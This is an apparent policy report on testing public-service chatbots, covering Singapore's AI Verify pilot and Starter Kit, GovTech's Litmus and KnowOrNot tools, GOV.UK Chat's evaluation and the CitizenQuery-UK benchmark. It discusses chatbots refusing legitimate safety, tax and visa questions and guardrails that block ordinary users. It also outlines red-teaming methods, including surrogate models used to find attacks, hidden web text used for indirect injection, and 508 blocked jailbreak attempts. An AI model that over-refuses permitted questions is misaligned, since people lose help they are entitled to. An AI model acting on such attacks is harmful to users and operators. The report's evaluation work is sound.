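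IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which might not want a government body to know how often their chatbot fails. But it also means no one can learn from the pilot what share of the 17 applications were good enough to release, or whether outside testing made them better.

Testers may also disagree. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted common standards so that two testers would reach the same outcome for the same system, and some also wanted an accreditation scheme for testing firms. These firms would gain from a bigger market for their services, but their concern is reasonable because, without common standards, an agency that hires one firm can't easily know whether another would have reached the same verdict.

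### An insurer's road safety chatbot

One of the 17 case studies covers a public chatbot that works much like a government one. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a service on the website of an unnamed multinational insurer. Anyone can use it without logging in. It gives safe-driving advice using RAG, drawing mainly on one public document of about 200 pages. The tester was Verify-AI, which is separate from the AI Verify Foundation.

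The insurer's main worry was that wrong driving advice would damage its reputation. The tester turned this into six technical risks: hallucination, false refusal, inconsistent answers to the same question, toxic output, bias, and jailbreaks or similar attacks. A government agency would probably choose a similar list, but it should start from the harm to the person who gets the wrong answer. An error that nobody notices can harm that person without damaging the agency's reputation.

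Verify-AI could see only the chatbot's final answers. It didn't know which model the chatbot used, what its guardrails were or which passages it had retrieved. The firm tested it in three ways:

1. **Questions that the document answers.** Verify-AI cut the document into passages of various lengths and had a language model write questions from them. It put these to the chatbot. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the meaning of the source text, and a simple text comparison checked the citation. The firm also counted refusals, having first filtered the questions so that all of them deserved an answer.
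2. **Questions about driving that the document may not answer.** These came from other documents, from language models' general knowledge and from people. They tested whether the chatbot would make something up when its source ran out.
3. **Attacks.** Verify-AI trained several models to imitate the chatbot, used them to find the most promising attacks, and then tried those on the chatbot itself.

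The firm used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 of the second kind and 50,000 attacks. It made several hundred thousand queries in total, presumably because it repeated some to check for consistency. It also compared the automated judges with human graders and used statistical methods to check how reliable their verdicts were.

The chatbot hallucinated frequently in the test. It also often refused reasonable safety questions, and many of the errors in its accuracy score were refusals rather than false statements. An agency would want to count the two separately, since a refusal usually does less harm. The case study gives no rates for accuracy, hallucination or refusal, so readers can't judge whether the insurer should have kept the chatbot online.

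The method also often produces questions that use the source passage's own terms and ask about something the passage covers. This weakness matters more for benefits or tax, where real users ask about their "heating payment" and don't mention their savings. A chatbot could answer thousands of generated questions well and still leave out a condition that appears in a different part of the guidance.

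Verify-AI struggled to confirm hallucinations and find their causes because it could not see what the chatbot had retrieved. LITRG had the same problem with GOV.UK Chat. An agency that commissions its own test can avoid this problem by giving the tester its search logs.

Such a test can take little time and money. The insurer's technical team spent about 8 hours on this one and the tester's staff about 38, while fees for commercial language models came to less than £1,000. These figures exclude Verify-AI's earlier spending on its methods and the computing hardware it already owned. Even so, an agency planning to serve millions of people should be able to afford a test on this scale.

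### The Starter Kit

IMDA turned the lessons of the pilot into voluntary guidelines. It published a draft for consultation in May 2025 and released version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the following January. The draft covered the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. Version 1.0 adds bias in decision making and renames data disclosure "data leakage".

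| Risk | What it might look like in a government chatbot | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot gives the wrong income limit for a benefit | Compare its answers with expected answers or source pages; ask off-topic questions to see if it declines |
| Bias in decision making | It recommends different schemes to men and women in the same situation | Compare results between groups; change one personal detail and ask again |
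| Undesirable content | It produces abusive or illegal material | Try to elicit such material; check that harmless questions still get answers |
| Data leakage | It reveals personal data or its confidential instructions | Try to extract each type of sensitive data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hidden text on a web page changes its answer | Attack it directly through the chat and indirectly through the material it reads |

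To measure accuracy, the Kit recommends breaking a long answer into separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. For example, Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rent. Suppose the expected answer makes two claims: landlords get a £1,000 allowance, and they must choose between it and deducting their expenses. An answer with only the first claim would score 100% for precision and 50% for completeness.

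IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. This seems like poor advice for a government chatbot, whose users may not suspect that the answer leaves out a condition.

The Kit also advises testers to check the search and the writing separately, because a chatbot can retrieve irrelevant pages and still happen to give the right answer.

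As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It acknowledges that detecting rare failures requires far more, but its estimate is too low. In a footnote, it says roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If one answer in 10,000 fails at random, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

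IMDA says no single pass mark can suit every application, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Like Britain's testing framework, the Kit tells each organisation to set its own pass mark before testing. It also asks for documented evidence to support any later change. For severe harms, where even rare failures are unacceptable, the Kit recommends "hard gates". For example, a system should have no failures on the prepared test for content that encourages self-harm. An agency could also set a hard gate for false assurances that someone owes no tax, but the Kit leaves that choice to the agency.

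### What binds Singapore's agencies

Companies in Singapore can read the Starter Kit but don't have to follow it. Government agencies have binding rules, but the public can't read all of them. The main source is IM8, the manual that governs the public sector's information technology. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the government has not published IM8 in full, and that the manual's 2024 revision introduced controls that vary with risk.

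 The same work, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), describes the Responsible AI Playbook for public officers as technical guidance.

The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the rest of government, administers the IM8 manual. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that the revised manual gives the owners of digital systems more freedom to tailor their security plans. Agencies can also hire private testers through a bulk contract, but the contract covers cybersecurity. A security tester might find a way to steal data from a chatbot without checking whether it answers questions about childcare subsidies correctly.

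The government has said more about testing the AI tools its own staff use. In a parliamentary reply in May, MDDI (2026) said these tools undergo safety and accuracy testing before deployment, and that officers remain responsible for the replies they draft. The reply didn't cover chatbots that answer the public directly. The case for testing those is stronger because no officer reads their answers first. IM8 may require accuracy tests for them too, but an outsider can't confirm it.

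Litmus, one of several testing tools GovTech has built for agencies, sends an application 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing responses, in categories such as security, political content and specialised advice. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, so it could fail 80 prompts and still pass. GovTech reasons that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every clever attack. Agencies can change the threshold, and even one failure that could mislead citizens on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation. The 95% measures safety under provocation, so it can't be compared with the 90% accuracy that GDS reported for GOV.UK Chat.

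Another GovTech tool, KnowOrNot, comes closer to testing accuracy. It generates questions and answers from an agency's documents, removes the information needed for one of the answers, and then gives the model that question. The model should decline to answer. This would be a good test for errors like the one LITRG found about the gift of a house, if a missing page caused that error.

GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) suggests that agencies test with Litmus and add Sentinel, its set of guardrails, before launch. It doesn't mention a penalty for skipping either step.

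The pilot required an outside tester, and some public bodies took part, including Synapxe and the government's homeland security technology agency, HTX. But no published rule requires an agency to have an outside firm check a public chatbot's answers. GovTech is partly checking its own work if it tests a chatbot it helped to build.

### What the public could see before the 2026 beta

Singapore's government information chatbot, Chat.Gov.SG, was in beta by August 2026. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* lists ServiceSG, GovTech and MDDI as its developers, in collaboration with OpenAI. GovTech may well have run Litmus on it, but the official descriptions don't mention a test.

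SupportGoWhere's user information page, *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, explains that the chatbot summarises official websites and can point people to support based on their circumstances. It warns that translations may not be fully accurate and that the chatbot doesn't assess eligibility or submit applications. The page gives no accuracy figure, number of test questions or name of an outside tester.

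These warnings are useful, but the chatbot's task is harder than they suggest. The Public Service Division says the chatbot makes "personalised recommendations", but the information page has an instruction not to share personal or sensitive information. A person looking for help with a disability or a debt may have to choose between following that instruction and getting a relevant answer. A beta is a reasonable way to find such problems, but the public has no published baseline for judging whether the chatbot improves.

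Singapore already has a format that agencies could use to publish information about their chatbots. In July 2026 IMDA released voluntary guidelines that encourage chatbot providers to publish a plain-language "info card", which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared to a medicine label. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), the card should cover a chatbot's limits, its use of data, and its safety and reliability practices. The National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board plan to refer to the guidelines for their own public chatbots.

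## Tests on prepared questions and deliberate attacks

An offline test runs a chatbot on prepared questions, without involving the public. It is easy to repeat, so an agency can run it again each time it changes the model or the instructions. The testers in Singapore's pilot ran offline tests but published almost no scores. More figures are available from Britain, where GDS has described how it tests GOV.UK Chat, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on access to data, has graded 11 language models on questions about government services.

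### Building the test

A team first collects questions, perhaps from helpline records, staff or a language model given the official pages. For each question, someone writes a reference answer with what a correct reply should include. The team then runs the questions through the chatbot and grades each reply against its reference answer.

*govuk-chat-evaluation* describes software that the Government Digital Service (GDS) built to test parts of the chatbot separately. To test how the chatbot sorts questions, GDS pairs each question with the correct category, such as a greeting or a request for advice. To test the final reply, it pairs questions with an "ideal answer". If scores drop after a change, the separate tests help engineers find which part caused the drop.

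The test results can be no more reliable than the reference answers. If the reference answer to the heating payment question said only that the pensioner could keep the money, a chatbot that also warned about other income would get no credit for the warning and might lose marks for it.

GDS keeps its test questions private. This is sensible, because a developer who has seen the questions can tune a system to answer them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the set includes enough questions about people with, for example, four sources of income.

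### Six criteria and one tax question

The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, and an answer can pass some and fail others. In the Open Data Institute's own tests, for example, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline to follow without checking the charity's legal form.

Suppose a government chatbot did the same. A user asks, "HMRC wants a tax return from our small charity. When is it due?" The chatbot replies, "You must file online by 31 January," and links to the page on Self Assessment deadlines. That deadline is normally right for a charity set up as a trust, but a charity set up as a company files a different return, due 12 months after its accounting period ends.

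| Criterion | What GDS looks for | How the charity's answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK pages that the system retrieved | Passes, because the linked page gives this date |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Passes, because the user asked for a deadline and got one |
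| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | Depends on the charity: right for a trust, wrong for a company |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Fails, because it doesn't say that the deadline depends on legal form |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Unknown until testers ask the question several more times |
| Reputational safety | The answer avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government | Passes a check for offensive or political content, though a charity fined for filing late might complain publicly |

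Other answers would fail in different ways. If the system retrieved only the page for trusts but the model added the company deadline from its training data, the answer would be accurate and complete but not grounded. It would be correct only until the rules changed. A refusal would contain no false statements, but it would lower the answer rate and leave the charity without a date.

GDS says it aimed for each new version to do better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because a more cautious chatbot usually gives fewer wrong answers and refuses more questions.

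GDS's most recent published accuracy figure, 90%, combines several of the criteria. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the answers they marked as inaccurate addressed only part of the question. Another agency could report a higher figure for a worse chatbot if it counted only false statements as inaccurate.

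### What CitizenQuery-UK found

The ODI's test, CitizenQuery-UK, is publicly available. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and reference answers from them (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026). The model wrote on behalf of invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. It also imitated the style of questions on Reddit and other forums, because machine-written questions tend to be tidier than real ones. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs across all 16 main topics on the site. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice.

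The researchers then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models. They tested four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500 because access was limited. A small classifier set aside any reply that declined to answer. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each remaining reply into claims and checked whether the reference answer supported them.

The score combines two measures:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply
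- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose the reference answer contains 10 facts and the reply makes 16 claims, of which 12 are supported. Precision is 0.75, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and the score is about 0.86.

The table gives the results when the models received only the question and a basic instruction. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in a reply beyond the number of facts in the reference.

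| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 (500 questions) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
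| ChatGPT o3 (500 questions) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 (500 questions) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o (500 questions) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Every model's median score is well above its mean because a minority of very poor answers, which the researchers call a "long tail", pulls the mean down. ChatGPT 5.2 is a clear example. Its figures are roughly what they would be if about one answer in seven scored zero and the rest scored around 0.95, although other patterns could also produce them.

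An agency should probably care more about the worst answers than about the median. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median score than ChatGPT 5.2 but a higher mean, and its scores varied much less. It may therefore have seriously misled fewer people, even though its best answers were no better.

An answer can get a low score even if it is true. If a reply includes a true statement from another GOV.UK page, the statement counts as unsupported unless the reference answer also contains it. But the ODI also found serious errors. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B included the false claim that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman included the claim that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

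A high recall score can also hide omissions, because the measure counts the supported claims in a reply, not the reference facts it covers. A long reply could restate nine of ten reference facts in various ways, omit the condition that decides the case, and still score 1. LITRG and Which? found omitted conditions more often than any other fault in GOV.UK Chat, so an agency that used this test would need to check for them separately.

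The grading may have been generous too. Half of Claude's answers scored at least 0.92, which is possible only if the grading model accepted at least six in seven of their claims. Yet Claude's replies contained, on average, about 17 more claims than the reference answers, and it is surprising that references averaging only about 500 characters could support so much. However, the researchers checked 100 outputs from various stages of the process by hand and report that the automated scores agreed well with human grades.

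### Knowing when not to answer

The models almost never declined to answer. The classifier wrongly labelled about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal, so most of the refusal rates in the table are too low to distinguish from its errors. The researchers generated every question from a GOV.UK page that answers it, so a perfect model would never need to decline. But it is worrying that the models also answered the questions they got wrong, when they could have admitted that they didn't know.

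A better test would include questions that the chatbot has no basis for answering. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) ran such a test with the GovTech tool that removes the relevant information before asking a question. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules.

With a simple instruction to cite sources and say when it found nothing relevant, the model declined 40% of the questions. With a stricter instruction to rely only on the supplied material, it declined 61%. In both tests, the system also searched for related passages, as a government chatbot would. Under the stricter instruction, only a third of the answers it gave were even partly correct, so about a quarter of all the questions got a mostly incorrect answer.

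Newer models may well decline more reliably. But GOV.UK Chat also depends on an instruction to use only the retrieved pages, so GDS needs to test how often its current model follows that instruction. An agency can do this with little effort by removing some pages from a copy of the system and asking it about their content.

### Shorter answers and other limits

Long answers can bury the one fact a person needs, so an agency might want its chatbot to be brief. The ODI's researchers repeated their test with three sample questions and answers in the instructions to show the models the style they wanted. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell the most, from 0.84 to 0.80, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by less than 0.01.

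The evidence is fairly weak for the Open Data Institute's statement that accuracy fell when researchers forced models to be more concise. The researchers added examples to the instructions, which can affect more than length, and the scoring formula gives longer replies more chances to reach full recall. ChatGPT 5.2 became briefer and scored slightly higher. An agency that wants short answers should test them, but it has no strong reason to expect them to be less accurate.

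A larger limit is that CitizenQuery-UK tested general models, which answered from their training data. A finished RAG service could be much more accurate than the same model alone, or it could add new errors by retrieving the wrong page. Companies have also released newer models since the test. The scores are therefore most useful as a rough baseline for what people might have got from a commercial chatbot around the start of 2026.

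GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. An agency could let others check such a claim by testing its finished service on the public questions in CitizenQuery-UK. It would first have to update the reference answers, which go out of date as GOV.UK changes. The ODI plans to refresh the set regularly and has kept part of it private, which should make it harder for developers to train models on the questions.

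### When a language model does the grading

GDS and the ODI both use a language model to mark chatbot replies, a method called LLM-as-judge, and most testers in Singapore's pilot did the same. The judge model usually receives the question, the reply, a reference answer and grading instructions.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, notes that judge models may be biased towards longer replies, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. The last bias could matter for CitizenQuery-UK, where a Llama model graded the answers and two Llama models came second and third. Anthropic's Claude models write the answers for GDS's chatbot, and GDS's software can use judges from Amazon's Nova family, which is a sensible precaution against this bias.

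To check a judge, a team has experts grade some of the same answers and counts how often the two agree. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) provides an example close to government work. It compared a judge model with human graders on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, using official answers as the reference:

| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marked it correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
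| Judge marked it incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers. However, some of that agreement would happen by chance. People passed 72% of the answers and the judge passed about 62%, so two graders who handed out marks at random in those proportions would still agree about 55% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

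Kappa here is about 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when most of a chatbot's answers are correct. If 90% are correct, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 90% of the time, but it will miss every wrong answer and its kappa will be zero.

In the health studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. One study reported 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of answers but with the majority of experts on only 51%. An agency could truthfully report only the higher of those two figures.

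Judges did better with narrow tasks and clear marking rules than when grading open-ended counselling. Tax and benefits questions may suit them fairly well because the rules are written down, but an agency would still need to test its own judge on its own topics.

A judge that is reliable on ordinary material can still fail on altered material. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers changed the concepts. A judge checking a benefits chatbot might similarly miss a wrong income limit in an answer that otherwise looks right.

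#### Strict and lenient judges

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It often failed answers that were correct but brief or underspecified, so it would have given an accuracy of 62%, while people's grading gave 72%. This kind of error makes a chatbot look worse than it is, but it could also lead a team to make answers longer than users need.

An AI judge can be too lenient when it checks whether sources support an answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human judges grade whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer. In the 6,742 cases that people graded from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same grade as the human judge 56% of the time. People graded 35% of these cases as no support, while GPT-4o graded 18% that way.

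Another person who carefully regraded a sample agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, though not closely with either, so the original judges weren't necessarily right. On a separate set of topics, where people saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, agreement was higher, at 72%. Seeing the grade may have helped them notice things, or it may simply have influenced them. An agency that wants experts to check its AI judge independently should hide the judge's grades from them.

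Thakur and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in a similar order. A judge model may therefore help engineers choose between two versions of a chatbot, even if its scores are too high or too low to support a claim about the chatbot's accuracy.

#### Correcting the score

An agency can estimate how far a judge's errors distort the overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a chatbot's true accuracy is 90%, this judge will correctly pass 81% of all answers and mistakenly pass another 3%, for a reported score of 84%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the reported score will be 60%. The judge's errors therefore make the gap between a good chatbot and a poor one look smaller than it is.

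The correction works backwards from the reported score:

true accuracy ≈ (reported score + share of incorrect answers rejected − 1) ÷ (share of correct answers passed + share of incorrect answers rejected − 1)

For the reported 84%, this gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 90%. To use the formula, the agency needs answers graded by experts, because it can't otherwise know the judge's two error rates. Enough of those answers must be incorrect, and incorrect answers may be hard to find if the chatbot is good.

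Comparing two versions is harder if the judge treats them differently. It might, for example, miss more errors in the version that writes longer answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any use of a single set of error rates for several models, state whether they have corrected the score, and publish the judge's error rates.

GDS uses both a judge model and subject experts to grade answers, so its accuracy figure doesn't rest on the model alone. Its official record lists the qualities the judge model measures, including factual precision and groundedness, but doesn't give the model's error rates. GDS could publish those rates without revealing any of the private test questions.

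Judges probably need reference answers to be of much use. When Foo and colleagues tried a judge that could search the web but had no reference answer, it rated 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. A team can write reference answers for a prepared test, but it won't have them for questions the public asks after launch.

### Red teaming and guardrails

Prepared questions mostly test how a chatbot responds to people who simply want an answer. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make it produce output it shouldn't, such as abuse or political propaganda under the government's name. These testers may be agency staff, other officials or outside specialists.

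Testers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) got inappropriate output from GOV.UK Chat before its first large public pilot in late 2024, and GDS said so openly at the time. GDS also worked with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. AISI has more expertise in such testing than most agencies could hire, but it belongs to the same department as GDS, so it isn't fully independent.

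According to the official record, AISI's assessment and a separate government security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, with the caveat that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. This seems the right way to report red teaming. Although it can prove that a fault exists, testers who find none have shown only that they couldn't break the system in the time they had.

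GOV.UK Chat checks both the question and the draft answer, so its output guardrail can stop inappropriate content even if the input guardrail missed the attempt or the user meant no harm. The two layers aren't completely independent, since both rely on a language model. *Output guardrails* records that in 2024 the GDS team considered checking each output rule with a separate call to a model, but chose to check all of them in one call, which was faster and cheaper. The team recognised that this would make decisions less transparent and that the longer instructions might fail because they were complex.

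#### What the 508 blocked attempts show

Users made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during its two public pilots, and the Government Digital Service says the chatbot's guardrails prevented all of them. Users asked roughly 26,500 questions in total, so about one in 50 was a jailbreak attempt, if each attempt was a single question.

This is encouraging, because the attempts came from real users rather than testers following a plan. But the post doesn't explain how GDS counted them. If GDS counted only the questions its own filter had flagged, the 508 wouldn't include any successful attempt that the filter missed. To rule this out, someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for inappropriate answers. GDS reviewed many conversations by hand, but it hasn't said whether it looked for missed attempts.

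Some of the 508 may also have been innocent questions. And people who join a pilot to try a new service may be less determined than those who would target one open to the whole country.

A chatbot that resists every jailbreak can still give ordinary people wrong answers, so an agency shouldn't offer red teaming as evidence that its chatbot is accurate. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing something offensive usually knows what they are doing, and the main damage is to the government's reputation. A pensioner who asks about a heating payment could get a wrong answer and not know it.

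#### The cost in refused questions

Stricter guardrails also block more legitimate questions. Suppose that 2% of questions are attacks, and a filter blocks all of them but also 1% of legitimate questions. Out of every 10,000 questions, it would block 200 attacks and 98 legitimate questions. About a third of the blocked questions would be legitimate, despite the 1% error rate.

These mistakes will probably affect some people more than others. GOV.UK Chat's output rules cover advice on anything illegal, for example, which could block help for someone who has overstayed a visa and wants to know how to put it right. Someone who asks whether they can go to prison for not paying council tax also has a good reason to ask. People in such situations may need official information more than most.

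A red-team report should therefore include a second set of questions that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, and give the share the chatbot refused. In 2024, GDS planned to track how often its output guardrail blocked acceptable answers, but it has not published that rate alongside the 508 attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much usefulness it gave up for safety.

Guardrails can also slow a chatbot down. GDS would like to show users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, and users liked this in tests. But GDS would first need to redesign some guardrails, presumably because the output check works on a complete answer.

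### What prepared questions leave out

Real users often don't know exactly what they are asking, whereas people who write test questions usually do. In an early trial, GOV.UK Chat produced a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). In a later website pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question.

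GDS responded by letting the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now puts the answer rate for in-scope questions at 88%. This is a good change, but it is awkward to test offline. In the charity example, the best reply may be to ask whether the charity is a trust or a company. That reply would probably score near zero on CitizenQuery-UK because it contains none of the facts in the reference answer. A tester could script the user's answer as "a trust", but a real volunteer treasurer might not know which it is.

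People also leave out facts because they don't realise they matter. An agency can partly allow for this by removing key details from its test questions and checking whether the chatbot asks for them or explains how the answer depends on them. The agency still won't learn whether users understand the follow-up question or answer it correctly. Some people in GDS's pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot couldn't offer.

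Offline tests also cannot show what people do after reading an answer. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted information from language models at least somewhat on topics including public services, legal matters and health. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a warning from the second International AI Safety Report that people may follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of an error or think the system knows better. The official setting may make this more likely. In GDS's early trial, some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

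At the launch of the ODI's research, Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argued that testers should judge trustworthiness from the point of view of the person relying on the information. A pensioner who reads only the first line of the heating payment answer could be misled, even though a grader who reads all of it might pass it as complete.

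## What a sample of graded answers can prove

The Government Digital Service reviewed its chatbot's answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from its second pilot. If the public asked 100,000 questions a day, the chatbot would answer that many in about 20 minutes. A release decision therefore relies on a small sample to judge a huge number of answers that nobody has graded. A random sample of this size, reliably graded, can estimate overall accuracy to within a couple of percentage points. It provides much less evidence about one topic or language, and very little about severe errors that happen once in 10,000 answers.

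### The margin of error around 90%

Suppose graders marked 90% of those 1,338 answers as accurate. (GDS doesn't say that its 90% figure comes from this particular sample, so this is only an illustration.) Another random sample would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary between samples by luck, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for it:

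standard error = √(share correct × share incorrect ÷ number of answers)

Here the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,338), or 0.82 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 91.6%. If the agency drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The agency would have to grade four times as many answers to halve the margin.

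A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It doesn't account for lenient graders, or for volunteers who ask easier questions than the public will. It also means little if someone picked the questions by hand. The 37 health questions that Gounder put to America.gov can prove that the chatbot gets particular answers wrong, but they can't establish its error rate.

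Margins also help show whether a chatbot has improved. The Government of Canada ran three trials of its chatbot, AI Answers, and reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% on samples of 800, 994 and 1,155 answers. The margin on the difference between two separate samples is 1.96 × √(first standard error² + second standard error²). The one-point rise from the first trial to the second has a margin of 2.1 points, so it could easily be luck. The 2.7-point rise from the first to the third has a margin of 1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be luck alone. But the government invited people to the third trial from different web pages, and an AI system graded 174 of the answers, so the chatbot itself may not have improved by that much.

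An agency can compare two versions of a chatbot more precisely by asking both the same questions. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the new version corrects 50 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 30 questions wrong that the old version got right, which raises accuracy from 88% to 90%. If the agency treats the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the two-point gain is 2.7 points. If it compares the versions question by question, as Miller recommends, the margin is 1.7 points, so the gain is probably real.

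### Fifty answers about one topic

The margin is much wider for a single topic or language. If only 50 of the graded answers concern a topic and 45 of them are correct, the same formula gives a margin of 8.3 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual formula for confidence intervals tends to make them too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If all 50 answers in a test are correct, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that standard software includes. For 45 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%. A chatbot with that score might be ready for release, or it might get about a fifth of its answers wrong.

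Canada's second trial had an even smaller subgroup, of 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French. Experts' scores for these answers were distributed much like those for the two official languages, which is mildly reassuring about the 22 languages together. But the sample averaged about four answers per language, and a chatbot that was right only half the time in one language would still get all four right about one time in 16. The government could therefore justifiably say that the results showed potential, but not that the chatbot works in any one of those languages.

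An agency needs about 385 graded answers per group to get a margin of error of three percentage points at 90% accuracy. Ten topics would take nearly 4,000 answers, three times the GDS sample. A random sample contains few questions on rare topics, so the agency would have to seek out extra ones and then weight each topic in the overall score by how often people ask about it.

### Several questions from one person

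These formulas assume that each answer is independent of the others. In the GDS app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, about four each. If a landlord asks four questions about rent and the search misses the same page every time, the four wrong answers have a single cause.

Miller gives a correction for questions that come in groups. When the groups are the same size, it simplifies to:

corrected margin = ordinary margin × √(1 + (questions per person − 1) × correlation)

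A correlation of 0 means that one wrong answer doesn't help predict whether the same person's other answers are wrong, and 1 means that each person's answers are all right or all wrong. If the 1,338 answers went to people who asked four questions each, a correlation of 0.3 would widen the margin from 1.6 to 2.2 points. A correlation of 1 would widen it to 3.2 points, as if the agency had graded only about 335 answers.

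Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Canada's second trial had about 1.4 questions per session, so grouping by user should matter less there. But different users can run into the same fault, for instance when hundreds ask about one outdated page. An agency should therefore check for grouping by source page as well as by user.

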